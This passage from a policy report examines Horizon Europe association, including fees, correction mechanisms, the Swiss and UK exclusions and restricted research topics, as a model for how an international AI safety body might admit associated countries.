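### What a body could promise an associated country

An AI safety body can promise associated countries only what it controls, which includes its methods, training, staff posts and meetings. It can also test models with downloadable weights and share the results without asking anyone. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and several other national institutes already use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. An associated country needs no agreement to download Inspect, but it might well pay for help using it.

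For pre-release access to closed models, the body could promise to ask the developer on an associated country's behalf, or to include the country's experts in its own testing team, but it might not be able to keep either promise. June's directive applied to people by nationality, so it would have barred an expert on loan from an associated country even if they worked in San Francisco. In a later letter, Lutnick readmitted foreign employees of the entities he had approved, which suggests that such an expert would be more likely to keep access as an employee of an approved institute than as a visiting official.

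A stronger promise would require the developer and its home government to accept obligations too, and the US has so far shown little interest in binding itself. Full membership would not solve the problem, since the UK's institute lost access to the newest American models even though the UK coordinates the Network.

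## What does a country pay and receive when it associates with Horizon Europe?

An associated country pays the EU a yearly contribution, usually based on the size of its economy. In return, its researchers can compete for Horizon Europe grants on almost the same terms as researchers in the EU. Its officials may attend the committees that help run the programme but cannot vote in them. The EU can promise these benefits in a treaty because it controls the grant money. An AI safety body controls less, so it could promise less, but it could still use many of the same arrangements.

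### Which countries are eligible

Article 16 of the Horizon Europe regulation opens the programme to four groups of countries. A country's group determines where its terms come from and whether the EU may exclude parts of the programme from that country's agreement.

| Group | Source of the terms | May the EU leave parts out? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-EU members of the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market | The EEA agreement | No | Iceland, Norway |
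| Countries joining the EU, candidates and potential candidates | A framework agreement and a specific agreement | No | Serbia, Turkey, Ukraine |
| Countries in the EU's neighbourhood policy | A framework agreement and a specific agreement | Yes | Egypt, Israel, Tunisia |
| Other countries that meet set criteria | An agreement on taking part in EU programmes | Yes | Canada, Japan, UK |

A country in the "other" group must have good capacity in science, technology and innovation. It must be committed to a rules-based open market economy, with fair treatment of intellectual property and respect for human rights, backed by democratic institutions. It must also promote policies that improve its citizens' economic and social well-being. The regulation sets no measurable threshold for these criteria, so the EU has wide discretion. Egypt did not have to meet them when it associated in 2025, because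 it qualified as a neighbour.

The regulation also requires each agreement with these other countries to fairly balance what the country pays and what it gains, and to let the EU check how recipients spend its money. Any associated country should, as far as possible, open its own equivalent programmes to EU researchers.

### From first enquiry to legal effect

A country that wants to associate first tells the EU, then holds exploratory talks, and then negotiates, according to ERA Portal Austria. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must authorise the negotiations. Singapore expressed interest in April 2024 and the Council authorised negotiations that November, but the two sides had not reached an agreement by April 2026, as Renda, Yeung and colleagues (2026) report in *Globalising FP10*, a study from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

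Australia went much faster. It began exploratory talks in September 2025, and its prime minister announced formal negotiations on 24 March 2026, alongside a free trade agreement and a security and defence partnership with the EU (Times Higher Education, *Australia fast-tracks Horizon Europe negotiations*, 2026). The negotiations ended on 9 June. Political will on both sides probably explains more of the difference in speed than the difficulty of the terms does.

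Researchers would miss application deadlines if they had to wait for a treaty to be signed and ratified. The Commission can therefore use transitional arrangements to treat a country's applicants as eligible while its agreement is still being concluded. Japanese applicants had this status from January 2026, and Japan signed its agreement on 30 July. An agreement may then take effect provisionally, before both sides have finished ratifying it. Some agreements are also backdated. Switzerland signed in November 2025, but its agreement covers grants from the whole 2025 budget. Morocco was still on the Commission's transitional list in July 2026, although its talks, which began in 2021, seem to have paused.

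The UK associated with Horizon Europe without a new treaty, because the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement of 2020 had already fixed the general terms for joining EU programmes. In December 2023 a joint committee of officials from both sides adopted a protocol that applied those terms to Horizon Europe and to Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. An AI safety body could use the same design, with lasting rules in the treaty and details that date quickly, such as which tests an associate may join, in a protocol that a committee can revise.

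### What the country's researchers can do

Association lets a country's researchers lead projects and receive EU money directly, and it makes them more useful as partners. A typical project needs at least three independent organisations from different countries, including at least one in an EU member state. The other two can be in associated countries, so a university in Norway or Canada helps a team qualify. A university in South Africa, which is not associated, can join the team but does not count towards the minimum.

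Some countries can receive funding without associating. The European Commission's *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (2026) names well over 100 low- and middle-income countries whose participants are automatically eligible. They include Kenya, a member of the Network, and Kazakhstan, Sierra Leone and South Africa, which each signed one of the autumn's AI declarations. But Renda and colleagues found that only about 1% of Horizon Europe funding reaches organisations in such countries, and that 36% of the eligible countries have received nothing. They blame weak research infrastructure and heavy paperwork, among other causes. Uptake might be just as low if an AI safety body did no more than declare poorer countries eligible for its training or results.

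Association does not always cover all of Horizon Europe, which has three main pillars. Pillar I funds individual researchers, mainly through the European Research Council (ERC). Pillar II receives a little over half the budget and funds international teams working on subjects such as health, energy and digital technology. Pillar III supports companies and innovation. The European Commission counted 22 associated countries on 10 July 2026. Japan became the 23rd later that month, according to the Commission's *Japan officially joins Horizon Europe* (2026).

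| Scope of association | Countries |
|---|---|
| Whole programme | Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Egypt, Faroe Islands, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Kosovo, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Tunisia, Turkey, Ukraine |
| Whole programme except one investment fund | UK |
| Pillar II only | Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea |
| Pillar II only, from January 2027 | Australia |

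Australian researchers will have associated status from that date under a transitional arrangement, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Union and Australia successfully conclude Horizon Europe negotiations* (2026). Australian organisations had already joined 239 projects without that status, typically at their own expense. They will still be unable to host ERC grants, which are worth up to €7 million each and which British and Swiss universities can host.

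The UK stayed out of the European Innovation Council (EIC) Fund, which buys shares in start-ups, and the EU reduces the British contribution to match. In July 2026 the Commission began treating British companies as eligible for the fund under a transitional arrangement. The EU may exclude even a country associated with the whole programme from individual competitions on security grounds.

### Observer seats and the joint committee

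The Commission runs Horizon Europe with the help of committees of member states, which vote on matters such as the work programmes that set out each year's competitions. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement lets the UK, an associated country, send observers when these committees discuss a programme it has joined. The observers receive the papers and can speak, and the EU covers their travel on the same basis as for member states. They must leave before a vote, and the EU then tells them the result. They cannot attend discussion of points reserved for member states.

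The joint committee is part of the association agreement, and the associated country is one of its two parties. The UK's is called the Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes, and a co-chair from each side signed the 2023 decision. The committee can examine complaints that a competition's conditions in effect exclude British applicants, respond when British researchers win too little funding, and change the participation fee from 2028, but it cannot decide what Horizon Europe funds.

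Much of its work is routine. According to minutes published by the European Commission, the EU side told the UK that British applications had risen encouragingly over the past year but that there was room for improvement in Pillars II and III. Overall participation was similar to the last years of the previous programme, Horizon 2020, and still below the British average for 2014 to 2020.

The country also accepts duties beyond its yearly payment. The UK must make every effort, within its own laws, to ease entry and residence for people working on the projects. EU auditors may visit British organisations that receive grants and copy their documents, and the EU's anti-fraud office can carry out on-site checks. If the Commission orders a British university to repay money, British authorities must enforce the order, and the EU's Court of Justice decides whether it is lawful. A government that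 wants association to keep its distance from an organisation may find these duties harder to accept than the payment. An AI safety body would probably want similar powers, including the right to check how associates store the test results it sends them.

### How the EU calculates the bill

The yearly payment has two parts: an operational contribution, which scales the programme's budget by the size of the country's economy, and a participation fee on top. In the Trade and Cooperation Agreement they work as follows:

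Operational contribution = programme budget for the year × (country's GDP ÷ EU's GDP)

Participation fee = 4% × operational contribution

The 4% rate is subject to a separate article of the agreement, so the UK does not necessarily pay 4% in a given year. An associate's contribution adds to the EU's own budget for the programme and does not reduce what member states pay.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's GDP is one tenth of the EU's and the programme's budget for the year is €12 billion. Its operational contribution is €1.2 billion, and the fee adds €48 million, for a total of €1.248 billion. If the country joined only a part of the programme with half the budget, it would contribute €600 million and pay a fee of €24 million. The EU later adjusts the contribution to reflect what it actually spent, and subtracts a share for competitions from which the country's researchers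 were excluded.

Earlier programmes did not adjust a country's payments for what it received, and countries with strong universities received much more than they paid. Israel paid €535 million into the programme that ran from 2007 to 2013 and received €875 million. The Horizon Europe regulation now requires an automatic correction when a country's receipts and payments differ significantly.

Under the UK's version of the correction, if British researchers win grants worth over 8% more than the UK contributed in each of two consecutive years, the UK must pay back the whole surplus for both years. If they win less than the UK contributed, the UK recovers only the part of the shortfall above 16%, as a reduction in its contribution two years later, under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Decision No 1/2023 of the Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2024).

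The table applies these rules to the invented country, which contributed €1.2 billion before the fee. It assumes that the whole budget goes to competitive grants, but the real calculation counts only the part of the contribution that pays for them.

| Grants won in the year | Difference from contribution | Result under the UK's terms |
|---|---|---|
| €1.35 billion, two years running | €150 million more (12.5%) | Pays another €150 million for each year |
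| €1.25 billion | €50 million more (about 4%) | No change |
| €1.05 billion | €150 million less (12.5%) | No credit, but may ask for a review |
| €0.9 billion | €300 million less (25%) | Credit of €108 million |

A 12.5% surplus therefore costs the country €150 million a year, while a 12.5% shortfall only entitles it to a review. The joint committee then has three months to propose remedies, which run for a year. If the shortfall still exceeds 16%, the country can leave the programme with 45 days' notice or ask for further changes, including to its future contributions.

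The UK gained the credit for losses in the 2023 settlement. The original agreement corrected only surpluses automatically, and after three years outside the programme, British researchers were likely to win less than before. The UK also paid nothing for 2021 to 2023, according to the UK government's *UK joins Horizon Europe under a new bespoke deal*. Any credit left when Horizon Europe ends will count only towards a successor programme, and only if the UK joins it. Martin Smith of the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, told Science Business, a news service on research policy, that this was no "cheque in the post" but welcomed it as a sign that both sides expected to continue. According to Renda and colleagues, later associates got better terms than the UK because their corrections apply at 8% in both directions.

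The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the UK's association to Horizon Europe and Copernicus* estimates the UK's bill for the two programmes together at almost €2.6 billion a year on average. Australia expects to pay about €24 million for 2027. Its leading universities, the Group of Eight, are paying half of that, according to Science Business' *Australia’s top universities are paying €12 million from their own pockets*.

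The UK's formula cannot produce a figure as low as €24 million. Australia's GDP was 9.3% of the EU's in 2023, and Pillar II has an average budget of about €6.8 billion a year under the regulation, so Australia would owe roughly €630 million under the formula. Renda and colleagues describe association payments as "pay-as-you-go", linked to participation and the funding received, and name Canada and New Zealand among the countries this suits. The €24 million may therefore be an entry payment, with further payments as Australian teams win grants. It is close to the participation fee alone, which would be 4% of €630 million, though that may be a coincidence.

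For an AI safety body, the Australian price is probably the more useful precedent, because a distant country with little idea of what it will gain is more likely to accept a small entry payment than a full share based on GDP. The correction would be much harder to copy. The EU can compare the value of grants with what a country paid, but nobody can put a comparable figure on a warning about a model or a set of test results. An associate that felt it was receiving too little information would need another remedy, such as the right to ask the joint committee for a review.

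### What associates gain

Renda and colleagues reviewed national evaluations and interviewed officials and research bodies from associated and poorer countries in February and March 2026. They conclude that countries value association mainly for access to research networks, large joint projects and shared facilities, and care less about getting their money back. Norway for a time paid in more than it received, but its evaluation still recommended staying in because of gains in research quality and innovation. It also recommended setting a target for financial returns. Iceland has historically received about €1.50 for every euro it paid.

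The figures for newer associates are encouraging but limited. Canadian involvement in proposals rose by around 300% in the first year of association, but this counts applications, not grants won. New Zealand's signed grants almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. Science Business reported in March 2026 that the Commission's data portal showed New Zealand joining five Pillar II projects in 2023, 11 in 2024 and six in 2025. An official in Wellington said that some successful projects had yet to appear in the data. These numbers are so small that a few more or fewer projects would change the trend.

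The UK evidence is the most detailed. British researchers won about €7.8 billion from Horizon 2020 across nearly 11,000 projects, and an evaluation for the UK's science ministry linked the funding to more highly cited research and to growth at participating companies. Because the UK was an EU member for almost all of that programme, these results are evidence of the benefits of taking part, but provide little evidence about association itself. Since returning as an associate, the UK has done best in Pillar I, where its researchers won 56 of the ERC's grants for established scientists in 2024, more than researchers from any other country.

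Renda and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is fragmented and often qualitative. Most of their interviewees work in or around the programme, and the Wellcome Trust, which funded the study, has supported British participation. Their conclusion is still plausible, because governments have kept paying when the financial return was poor, and rich countries with good universities have asked to join. But the same money might have achieved as much in a national scheme.

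Horizon Europe's networks grow out of joint projects, which its grants fund. An AI safety body that offered no grants might still attract associates if countries will pay for networks and knowledge, but observer seats and an annual conference might not produce the same relationships. Joint testing exercises would come closer.

The interviewees' main complaint was their limited say in how the programme is run. By contrast, the European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership, which runs medical trials mainly in Africa with some funding from Horizon Europe, gives its African member states full votes on its governing board. Each contributes €200,000 towards running costs, but in practice can provide staff time or laboratory space instead. This arrangement would suit the Network, whose members already contribute in kind. However, new rules allow only organisations in the EU and associated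 countries to coordinate the partnership's projects.

### What would change from 2028

Horizon Europe and the period covered by its current associations both end in 2027. Australia will have had one year of access by then. Countries that want to join the successor programme, also called Horizon Europe, will need new terms. The European Commission proposed the new programme in July 2025, with a budget of €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, compared with about €95 billion for the current programme.

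Under the UK's formula, an associate's bill would rise with the budget. If governments accepted the Commission's budget figure and spread it evenly over seven years, the invented country's annual bill would rise from €1.2 billion to €2.5 billion, plus a fee of €100 million. Its researchers could compete for more grants, but its finance ministry would have to pay first. Pillar II's share of the budget would fall from 54% to 43.4%, according to Science Business. The pillar's funding would still grow to about €76 billion, so countries admitted only to that pillar could also face higher bills.

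The programme's purpose would also change. Part of it would serve the European Competitiveness Fund, a proposed €409 billion fund to speed up strategic technologies in Europe. The Commission has not settled how far associated countries could take part in it, so they might help pay for research whose later, commercial stages were closed to them. The current regulation restricts Horizon Europe to civil applications, but the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, has said its successor will be "dual use by default", meaning open to both civil and military work. That could give the EU more reasons to exclude outsiders from particular projects.

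Associates also worry about how the EU spends their money. The Commission has considered using associates' contributions, mostly Switzerland's, for a biodiversity competition and a new start-up fund. The money might otherwise have paid for research training. Turkey objected because it expects to win less from the start-up fund. When the EU allocates an associate's money, the current regulation only requires it to "take into account" which parts of the programme the country's researchers join. Christian Ehler, who leads the European Parliament's work on the new programme, wants the money to "strictly follow" participation and the Commission to justify publicly any decision to exclude associates.

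Renda and colleagues recommend giving associated countries a structured role in the councils that would advise on priorities, and telling them the scope and price of association early. The price, at least, will have to wait until the member states agree the EU's next long-term budget, because the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which sets out their partial position, leaves every amount open until then.

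## What happened to Switzerland and the United Kingdom when their association was interrupted?

Switzerland has lost full association with the EU's research programmes twice, from 2014 to 2016 and from 2021 to 2024. The UK missed the first three years of Horizon Europe. Each time, the EU withheld association because of a separate dispute: immigration in 2014, Swiss access to the EU's single market in 2021, and trade with Northern Ireland in the UK's case. Both governments gave their researchers most of the money they would otherwise have won from the EU, but neither could replace the right to lead EU projects or a voice on the committees that plan the programme. Years of uncertainty also damaged some research partnerships.

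### Switzerland after the 2014 immigration vote

Switzerland first became an associated country in 2004, under one of seven agreements it had signed with the EU as a package in 1999. Another of the seven gave Swiss and EU citizens the right to live and work in each other's countries. Research is the only one of the seven subjects that regularly requires a new agreement, because each EU research programme ends after a few years, according to *Swiss Participation in the European Union's research and innovation programmes and initiatives* by the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI). The EU can therefore refuse a new research agreement every few years, a chance it does not have with the other six subjects.

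In February 2014 Swiss voters approved a popular initiative against mass immigration. The government then declined to sign a protocol extending free movement to Croatia, which had joined the EU the year before. In response, the EU stopped Switzerland from associating with Horizon 2020, which had just begun.

After several months of uncertainty, the two sides agreed on partial association from September 2014. Swiss researchers could again compete for ERC grants and the other awards in the programme's first pillar. They had missed two ERC competitions before then, so the government had asked the Swiss National Science Foundation to run substitutes. Switzerland was not associated with the second and third pillars, which covered industry and social problems, until the end of 2016. Its researchers could join international teams in those pillars, but the Swiss government had to pay for them.

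The partial agreement gave Switzerland until early 2017 to extend free movement to Croatians. In December 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a law implementing the immigration vote in a form the EU could accept, and full association began the following month.

According to SERI, the Swiss share of projects and funding was lower at the start of Horizon 2020 than at the start of the previous programme, and it recovered from 2016. The fall came before the Brexit referendum and the pandemic, so it is probably the clearest evidence of what an interruption does. SERI attributes the fall partly to lost access and partly to researchers' uncertainty about which rules applied. Teams form months before an application deadline, and a partner whose status is unclear puts the whole application at risk.

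### The second exclusion and the return

When Horizon Europe began in 2021, every country that had been associated with Horizon 2020 had transitional eligibility, labelled "to be associated". Switzerland lost this status after its government decided in May 2021 not to sign an institutional framework agreement with the EU. The agreement would have settled how Switzerland kept up with changes in single-market law and how the two sides resolved disputes.

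Swiss researchers could no longer enter about a third of the competitions, including those for ERC grants. In the competitions that stayed open, they could not coordinate projects, though researchers from outside countries had been able to do so in earlier programmes. The EU also stopped treating Switzerland as a participant in the ITER fusion experiment, which it had been part of since 2007.

Talks on a new set of agreements began in earnest in early 2024. Meanwhile, the EU let researchers in Switzerland apply for that year's ERC Advanced Grants, which go to established scientists. The ERC judged the applications and Switzerland paid the winners, according to Hnízdilová's *Meeting notes IGLO International Cooperation Working Group* (2025), an account of a briefing for national research offices in Brussels. The negotiators finished in December 2024. From 1 January 2025, a transitional arrangement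 let Swiss applicants compete for almost all Horizon Europe grants and coordinate projects again, according to SERI's *Status update* (2025).

Switzerland and the EU signed the EU Programmes Agreement in Bern on 10 November 2025, and it applies provisionally (Swiss government, *Switzerland and EU sign agreement on Swiss participation in EU programmes*, 2025). Switzerland rejoined the ITER project in 2026.

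Neither side has finished ratifying the agreement, which is part of a wider package on single-market access, electricity, health and food safety. The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November 2026 by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, but all 27 member states must still agree (Le News, *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland*, 2026). The upper house of the Swiss parliament backed it in principle in September by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026). The lower house set aside six days for it in the session that began on 30 November.

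A referendum is almost certain to follow. Two committees of the lower house disagree about which kind it should be, according to Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026). A simple majority of voters could approve the package in an optional referendum, while a mandatory one would also require a majority of the cantons, which is harder to win.

Swiss voters could therefore still put the research agreement at risk for reasons that have nothing to do with research, though the danger is not immediate. Participants in the Brussels briefing expected Swiss researchers to stay fully associated until the end of 2028, and said polls showed about 65% support for the package. In June 2026 voters also rejected an initiative to cap the Swiss population at ten million (Romy and Pisani 2026, *Swiss vote eases pressure, but EU agreements remain uncertain*). The cap might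 have led to a repeat of 2014.

### The UK's three years outside

The UK and the EU agreed in principle on association in December 2020, as part of their Trade and Cooperation Agreement. They declared that they intended to adopt the protocol on Horizon Europe as soon as they could. The EU did not pass the law establishing the programme until the end of April 2021, so the first few months of delay were to be expected.

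The European Commission then delayed the UK's association because of a dispute over Northern Ireland. The UK's withdrawal agreement required checks on goods arriving there from the rest of the UK, so that the land border with Ireland could stay open. British ministers postponed some of these checks without the EU's consent, and in 2022 they introduced a bill to override parts of the arrangement. The UK accused the EU of breaking its promise on research and opened formal consultations in August 2022.

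The UK and the EU settled most of the Northern Ireland dispute in February 2023 with the Windsor Framework. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that day that work on association could start as soon as the new deal was in place. The two sides did not agree on the money, including what the UK would pay for the years it had missed, until 7 September. Association began on 1 January 2024. The Northern Ireland dispute therefore accounts for roughly two of the three lost years, and bargaining and paperwork account for most of the rest.

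British applicants kept the status of "to be associated" throughout, so unlike the Swiss they could still enter EU competitions. But British universities could not receive EU funding until association took effect. In 2022 the ERC told its British winners that they could keep their grants only by moving to an institution in the EU or an associated country. Those who stayed could take equivalent funding from the British government.

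According to press reports that summer, about 150 researchers were affected and fewer than 20 moved. These figures are the most direct evidence of people leaving because of the exclusion, since each researcher had to choose between the grant and the British post. They probably underestimate the total effect, because they leave out anyone who moved before applying or turned down a job in Britain.

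### What the numbers can and cannot show

The table compares yearly averages. The Swiss figures for 2021 to 2024 come from SERI's *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (2025), and the British funding figures come from Renda and colleagues.

| | Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) | While outside | After the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss participations in EU projects | 710 a year | 567 a year | No comparable figure yet |
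| Funding for those participations | CHF 435 million a year | CHF 402 million a year, from the Swiss government | No comparable figure yet |
| Joint projects coordinated from Switzerland | About 40 a year | None in new competitions | Possible again since 2025 |
| Individual EU grants won in Switzerland | About 160 a year | Almost none; national substitutes | Possible again since 2025 |
| UK share of all participations | 9.6% | 4.4% (to October 2023) | No comparable figure |
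| EU funding won by the UK | €1.1 billion a year | Almost none; national guarantee | About €0.65 billion a year (2024–2025) |

Swiss participation fell by about a fifth, and the loss of individual grants seems to explain nearly all of the drop. Swiss institutions joined roughly 550 team projects a year under Horizon 2020 and about as many after 2021. Because the later programme was larger, those projects made up a smaller share of it.

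The Swiss share of all participations was 3.2% in the programme that ended in 2013, 2.8% in Horizon 2020, and 2.1% in Horizon Europe up to October 2023. Besides exclusion, SERI attributes this decline to more countries joining the programmes, which reduced everyone else's share, and to incomplete data for Horizon Europe. The pandemic distorts these figures less, because it disrupted research everywhere and would not obviously have lowered one country's share. The later funding total also looks smaller because the franc rose against the euro.

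Brexit makes the British figures much harder to interpret. SERI reports that British participation had nearly halved by late 2023 and thinks uncertainty about the UK's status was the most likely reason. But the joint committee's minutes imply that participation was already below its 2014–2020 average in the last years of Horizon 2020, when British researchers still had full rights, so the referendum had probably already made partners wary. Comparing the 2014–2020 average with 2021–2023 therefore counts some of the earlier damage from Brexit as an effect of exclusion.

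Some official statistics exaggerate the loss. The EU's data show British funding falling almost to zero, but only because the British government was paying its own participants. Swissinfo reported that Swiss federal spending on research fell by CHF 413 million, or 16%, between 2019 and 2021. The statistics office attributed this mainly to the end of payments to the EU. The government was setting up replacement grants at the time, so the fall does not measure how much research Switzerland lost.

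British results since 2024 have been uneven. By the end of 2025, the UK had received €1.3 billion from Horizon Europe. Per year, that is about 60% of its average under Horizon 2020, although more grants from recent competitions will probably follow. Renda and colleagues describe team projects as still recovering. Individual grants returned faster, as the 2024 ERC results showed, because an applicant with a good proposal and a university doesn't have to rebuild a team's contacts first.

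Knowing their status may also have helped the Swiss keep joining team projects. From the second half of 2021 they were outsiders, but their government had promised to fund them. British researchers spent nearly three years waiting for an association that ministers kept describing as close. In a joint statement that Renda and colleagues cite, European university associations complained that teams were leaving out partners because of administrative and legal uncertainty. The two cases are consistent with uncertainty doing more harm than clear exclusion, but they cannot prove it, and Brexit complicates one of them.

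Nobody seems to have measured the full harm to science. The official Swiss evaluation, SERI's *Impact of Switzerland's participation in the EU Framework Programmes* (June 2026), covers Horizon 2020, so it stops just before the longer Swiss exclusion began.

### What national money replaced

The Swiss government made CHF 2.65 billion available for the competitions of 2021 to 2024. About CHF 1.82 billion was for Swiss partners in EU projects that were still open to them, and CHF 829 million was for the parts of the EU programme that were closed to them. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, ran its own versions of the ERC's grants. SERI committed to funding each EU project for its full length whatever Switzerland's status became, subject to parliament's budgets, according to its *Horizon package 2021–2027*.

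Exclusion did not change the Swiss government's spending much. The replacement scheme averaged about CHF 660 million a year. In 2019, when Switzerland was an associate, it paid the EU CHF 562 million and its institutions won back CHF 502 million. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland has contributed around CHF 600 million since its return, which is probably a yearly figure. Near the end of the replacement scheme, in June 2025, the government added CHF 75 million because it expected requests to exceed the money available, and SERI began ranking the pending requests by priority.

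Under a guarantee that began in late 2021, the UK's national funding agency, UK Research and Innovation, paid British winners of EU competitions the full value of their grants. The total eventually passed £1 billion. Because the UK owed the EU nothing for those years, the guarantee probably cost the government much less than association would have. In early 2023 the Treasury took back £1.6 billion that it had set aside for association or an alternative. Ministers also published a plan for a national programme called Pioneer, which they dropped when the UK's association resumed.

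The UK kept its transitional eligibility, so its researchers still competed for grants with applicants from across Europe, and national money then replaced the missing EU funding. Swiss researchers mostly had to rely on national competitions, which compared them only with other people who wanted to work in Switzerland, so a national award of the same size probably helps a career less. The EU moved Switzerland closer to the British arrangement when it opened the 2024 Advanced Grants to Swiss applicants.

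National funding could not replace everything Switzerland lost. Swiss institutions had coordinated 277 joint projects under Horizon 2020, but Swiss funding could not make a Swiss laboratory the leader of an EU project. Switzerland also lost its place on the committees that discuss future funding competitions, and could expect to regain it only from November 2025, when Horizon Europe had two years left. Swiss companies could bid for work on ITER only where no company in the participating countries had the necessary skills.

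A country that lost its association with an AI safety body could not replace most of the benefits with its own money. Switzerland could pay a physicist who had lost an ERC grant, but a government cannot buy access to another institute's unpublished test results or an early warning about an unreleased model. The loss would also do harm sooner, because developers replace their frontier models within months, whereas many research projects survived the four years that Switzerland spent outside.

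The ERC's arrangement with Switzerland is easier to copy than the funding. While a dispute continued, an AI safety body could let the excluded country's specialists keep taking part in joint testing exercises and training at their own government's expense. The body would give up little, and the specialists would stay in touch with their colleagues.

### Whether the EU was right to link research to other disputes

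The EU saw these disputes as linked. Switzerland's first research association came in the same package as free movement. Switzerland takes part in the single market through many individual agreements, without accepting all the obligations of an EU member. If it could keep the most attractive programmes however the other negotiations went, the EU would have less to bargain with, and member states might ask why they accept all the rules. In 2014 the EU was also defending its newest member, whose citizens would otherwise have had fewer rights in Switzerland than other EU citizens.

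The British case was more about trust, because the UK was asking for new rights under one treaty while its ministers were trying to override part of another. In any case, no outside country is entitled to association, because the EU's members set up the programme and decide whom to admit.

Researchers and their governments objected that the reasons for the interruptions had nothing to do with science. Switzerland's SERI complained that the EU had tied research to "political developments in unrelated areas". In the UK, the House of Lords European Affairs Committee warned in 2022 that the delay was eroding researchers' confidence and that making scientific cooperation political could damage both sides. AERG, which represents ERC grant holders, welcomed the 2023 deal after "two years of damaging uncertainty".

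The interruptions harmed people who had no part in the disputes, including some who worked in the EU. An evaluation for the British government, which Renda and colleagues summarise, found that having a British partner raised a Horizon 2020 proposal's chance of success by about 2.4 percentage points. Strong teams may be more likely to choose British partners, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, a German or Italian laboratory that dropped a British partner in 2022 may well have lost a good collaborator.

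It is clearer that the pressure did harm than that it worked. The best evidence that it worked comes from 2014 to 2016, when the partial agreement set a deadline and the Swiss parliament acted just before it. The package now before Swiss voters would have Switzerland update its rules as EU law changes and would create a way to settle disputes, both of which the EU had long wanted. But Switzerland also had strong commercial reasons to negotiate. The Windsor Framework followed a change of prime minister and years of argument about trade, and research was probably a minor incentive.

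The EU put pressure on both countries without suspending an agreement in force. Switzerland's agreements had expired with the programmes they covered, and the EU declined to conclude new ones. It also declined to adopt a protocol for the UK that the main treaty already provided for. A clause limiting when an associate can be suspended, which an AI safety body might include in its agreements, would not have helped either country.

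A weakness of the British design, a lasting treaty with revisable protocols, is that either side can block a new protocol by doing nothing, because the joint committee can act only if both agree. One remedy would be to let an associate's existing rights continue until the two sides adopt a new protocol or one of them gives formal notice to end the agreement.

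## When can an associated country be shut out of sensitive work or suspended?

The EU can bar an associated country from particular Horizon Europe competitions because the subject is sensitive, and it can suspend some or all of the country's association because of how its government behaves. Every work programme so far has closed some competitions in this way. The European Commission proposed a partial suspension of Israel in July 2025, but the member states did not agree to it. An associated country can mostly plan around the limits on subjects, because the EU publishes them in advance. Suspension is harder to predict, but it is also difficult for the EU to impose. The greater risk is probably that the EU will decline to renew the agreement when a programme ends.

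### How the EU closes a competition

Article 22(5) of the European Union's Horizon Europe regulation covers research related to the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". The Commission may restrict competitions for this research to organisations in EU member states and any other countries it names. The article sets no test for what counts as strategic. Among associated countries, it protects only Iceland and Norway, because any limit on them must respect the agreement that created the European Economic Area (EEA).

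The Commission writes the restriction into the work programme, and a committee of member states votes on it. Approval takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Observers from associated countries leave before the vote. According to *Horizon Europe eligibility specificities*, a guide from Luxembourg's innovation agency, Luxinnovation, each restricted competition carries a notice in its eligibility section, so applicants can check before they start work. Projects already running continue, because the restriction applies only to new applicants.

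The article also lets the Commission, for "duly justified and exceptional reasons", exclude an organisation based in the EU or an associated country if a non-associated country, or an organisation from one, controls it. A British laboratory with an American owner, such as Google DeepMind, could therefore be ineligible even for a competition that is open to the UK. Some work programmes make an exception if the government of the country where the organisation is based approves guarantees that its participation will not harm the EU's interests. Many leading AI laboratories outside the US have American owners or investors, so an AI safety body that admitted companies from associated countries would also have to decide whether to exclude those controlled from non-associated countries.

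### The 2021 dispute over quantum and space research

The Commission first tried to use Article 22(5) in drafts of the first Horizon Europe work programme, which became public in March 2021. The drafts would have kept British, Swiss and Israeli researchers out of competitions in quantum computing and space, although the Commission expected all three countries to associate. The Commission wanted to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology in fields with military uses. Universities and several EU governments objected that the three countries had some of the best quantum research groups in the region and that European projects would be weaker without them.

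Governments and the Commission reached a compromise on 3 June after months of difficult talks, according to Research Professional News. They reduced the number of restricted projects and gave non-EU governments a chance to gain access to at least some of them through their association agreements.

This helped only countries that could conclude an agreement. Israel signed one in December 2021. Unrelated disputes held up the Swiss and British agreements, and Science Business reports that the Commission excluded both countries from sensitive quantum and space competitions.

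### What the EU restricts now

The European Research Council's *List of restricted topics in the HE main 2026-2027 WP* (2026) gives all 53 topics in the current work programme that fall under Article 22(5). For each topic, the Commission has specified which countries' organisations may take part.

| Who may take part | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| EU member states only | 2 | Sensors for tracking objects in orbit |
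| EU and EEA | 12 | Spaceports, radiation-resistant chips, a study of China's science system |
| EU, EEA and Israel | 6 | Quantum computing and quantum communication |
| EU, EEA and "positively assessed" associates | 15 | Frontier AI, AI agents, robotics |
| EU, EEA and all associates | 8 | Security of AI models, cryptography |
| All of these and some other countries | 10 | Raw materials, quantum standards |

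Associates other than Iceland and Norway therefore have no access to 14 of the 53 topics, and only Israel can join another six. Eighteen are open to every associate and restrict only non-associated countries. Access to the remaining 15 depends on an assessment of the country.

The list does not explain how a country passes the assessment or which countries have passed. Passing probably depends on the government's assurances about protecting sensitive results, since the 2021 compromise opened that route. A government considering whether to pay for association would want to know the criteria first. This uncertainty affects all the main topics on building advanced AI, including a project to develop safe frontier models that need less computing power.

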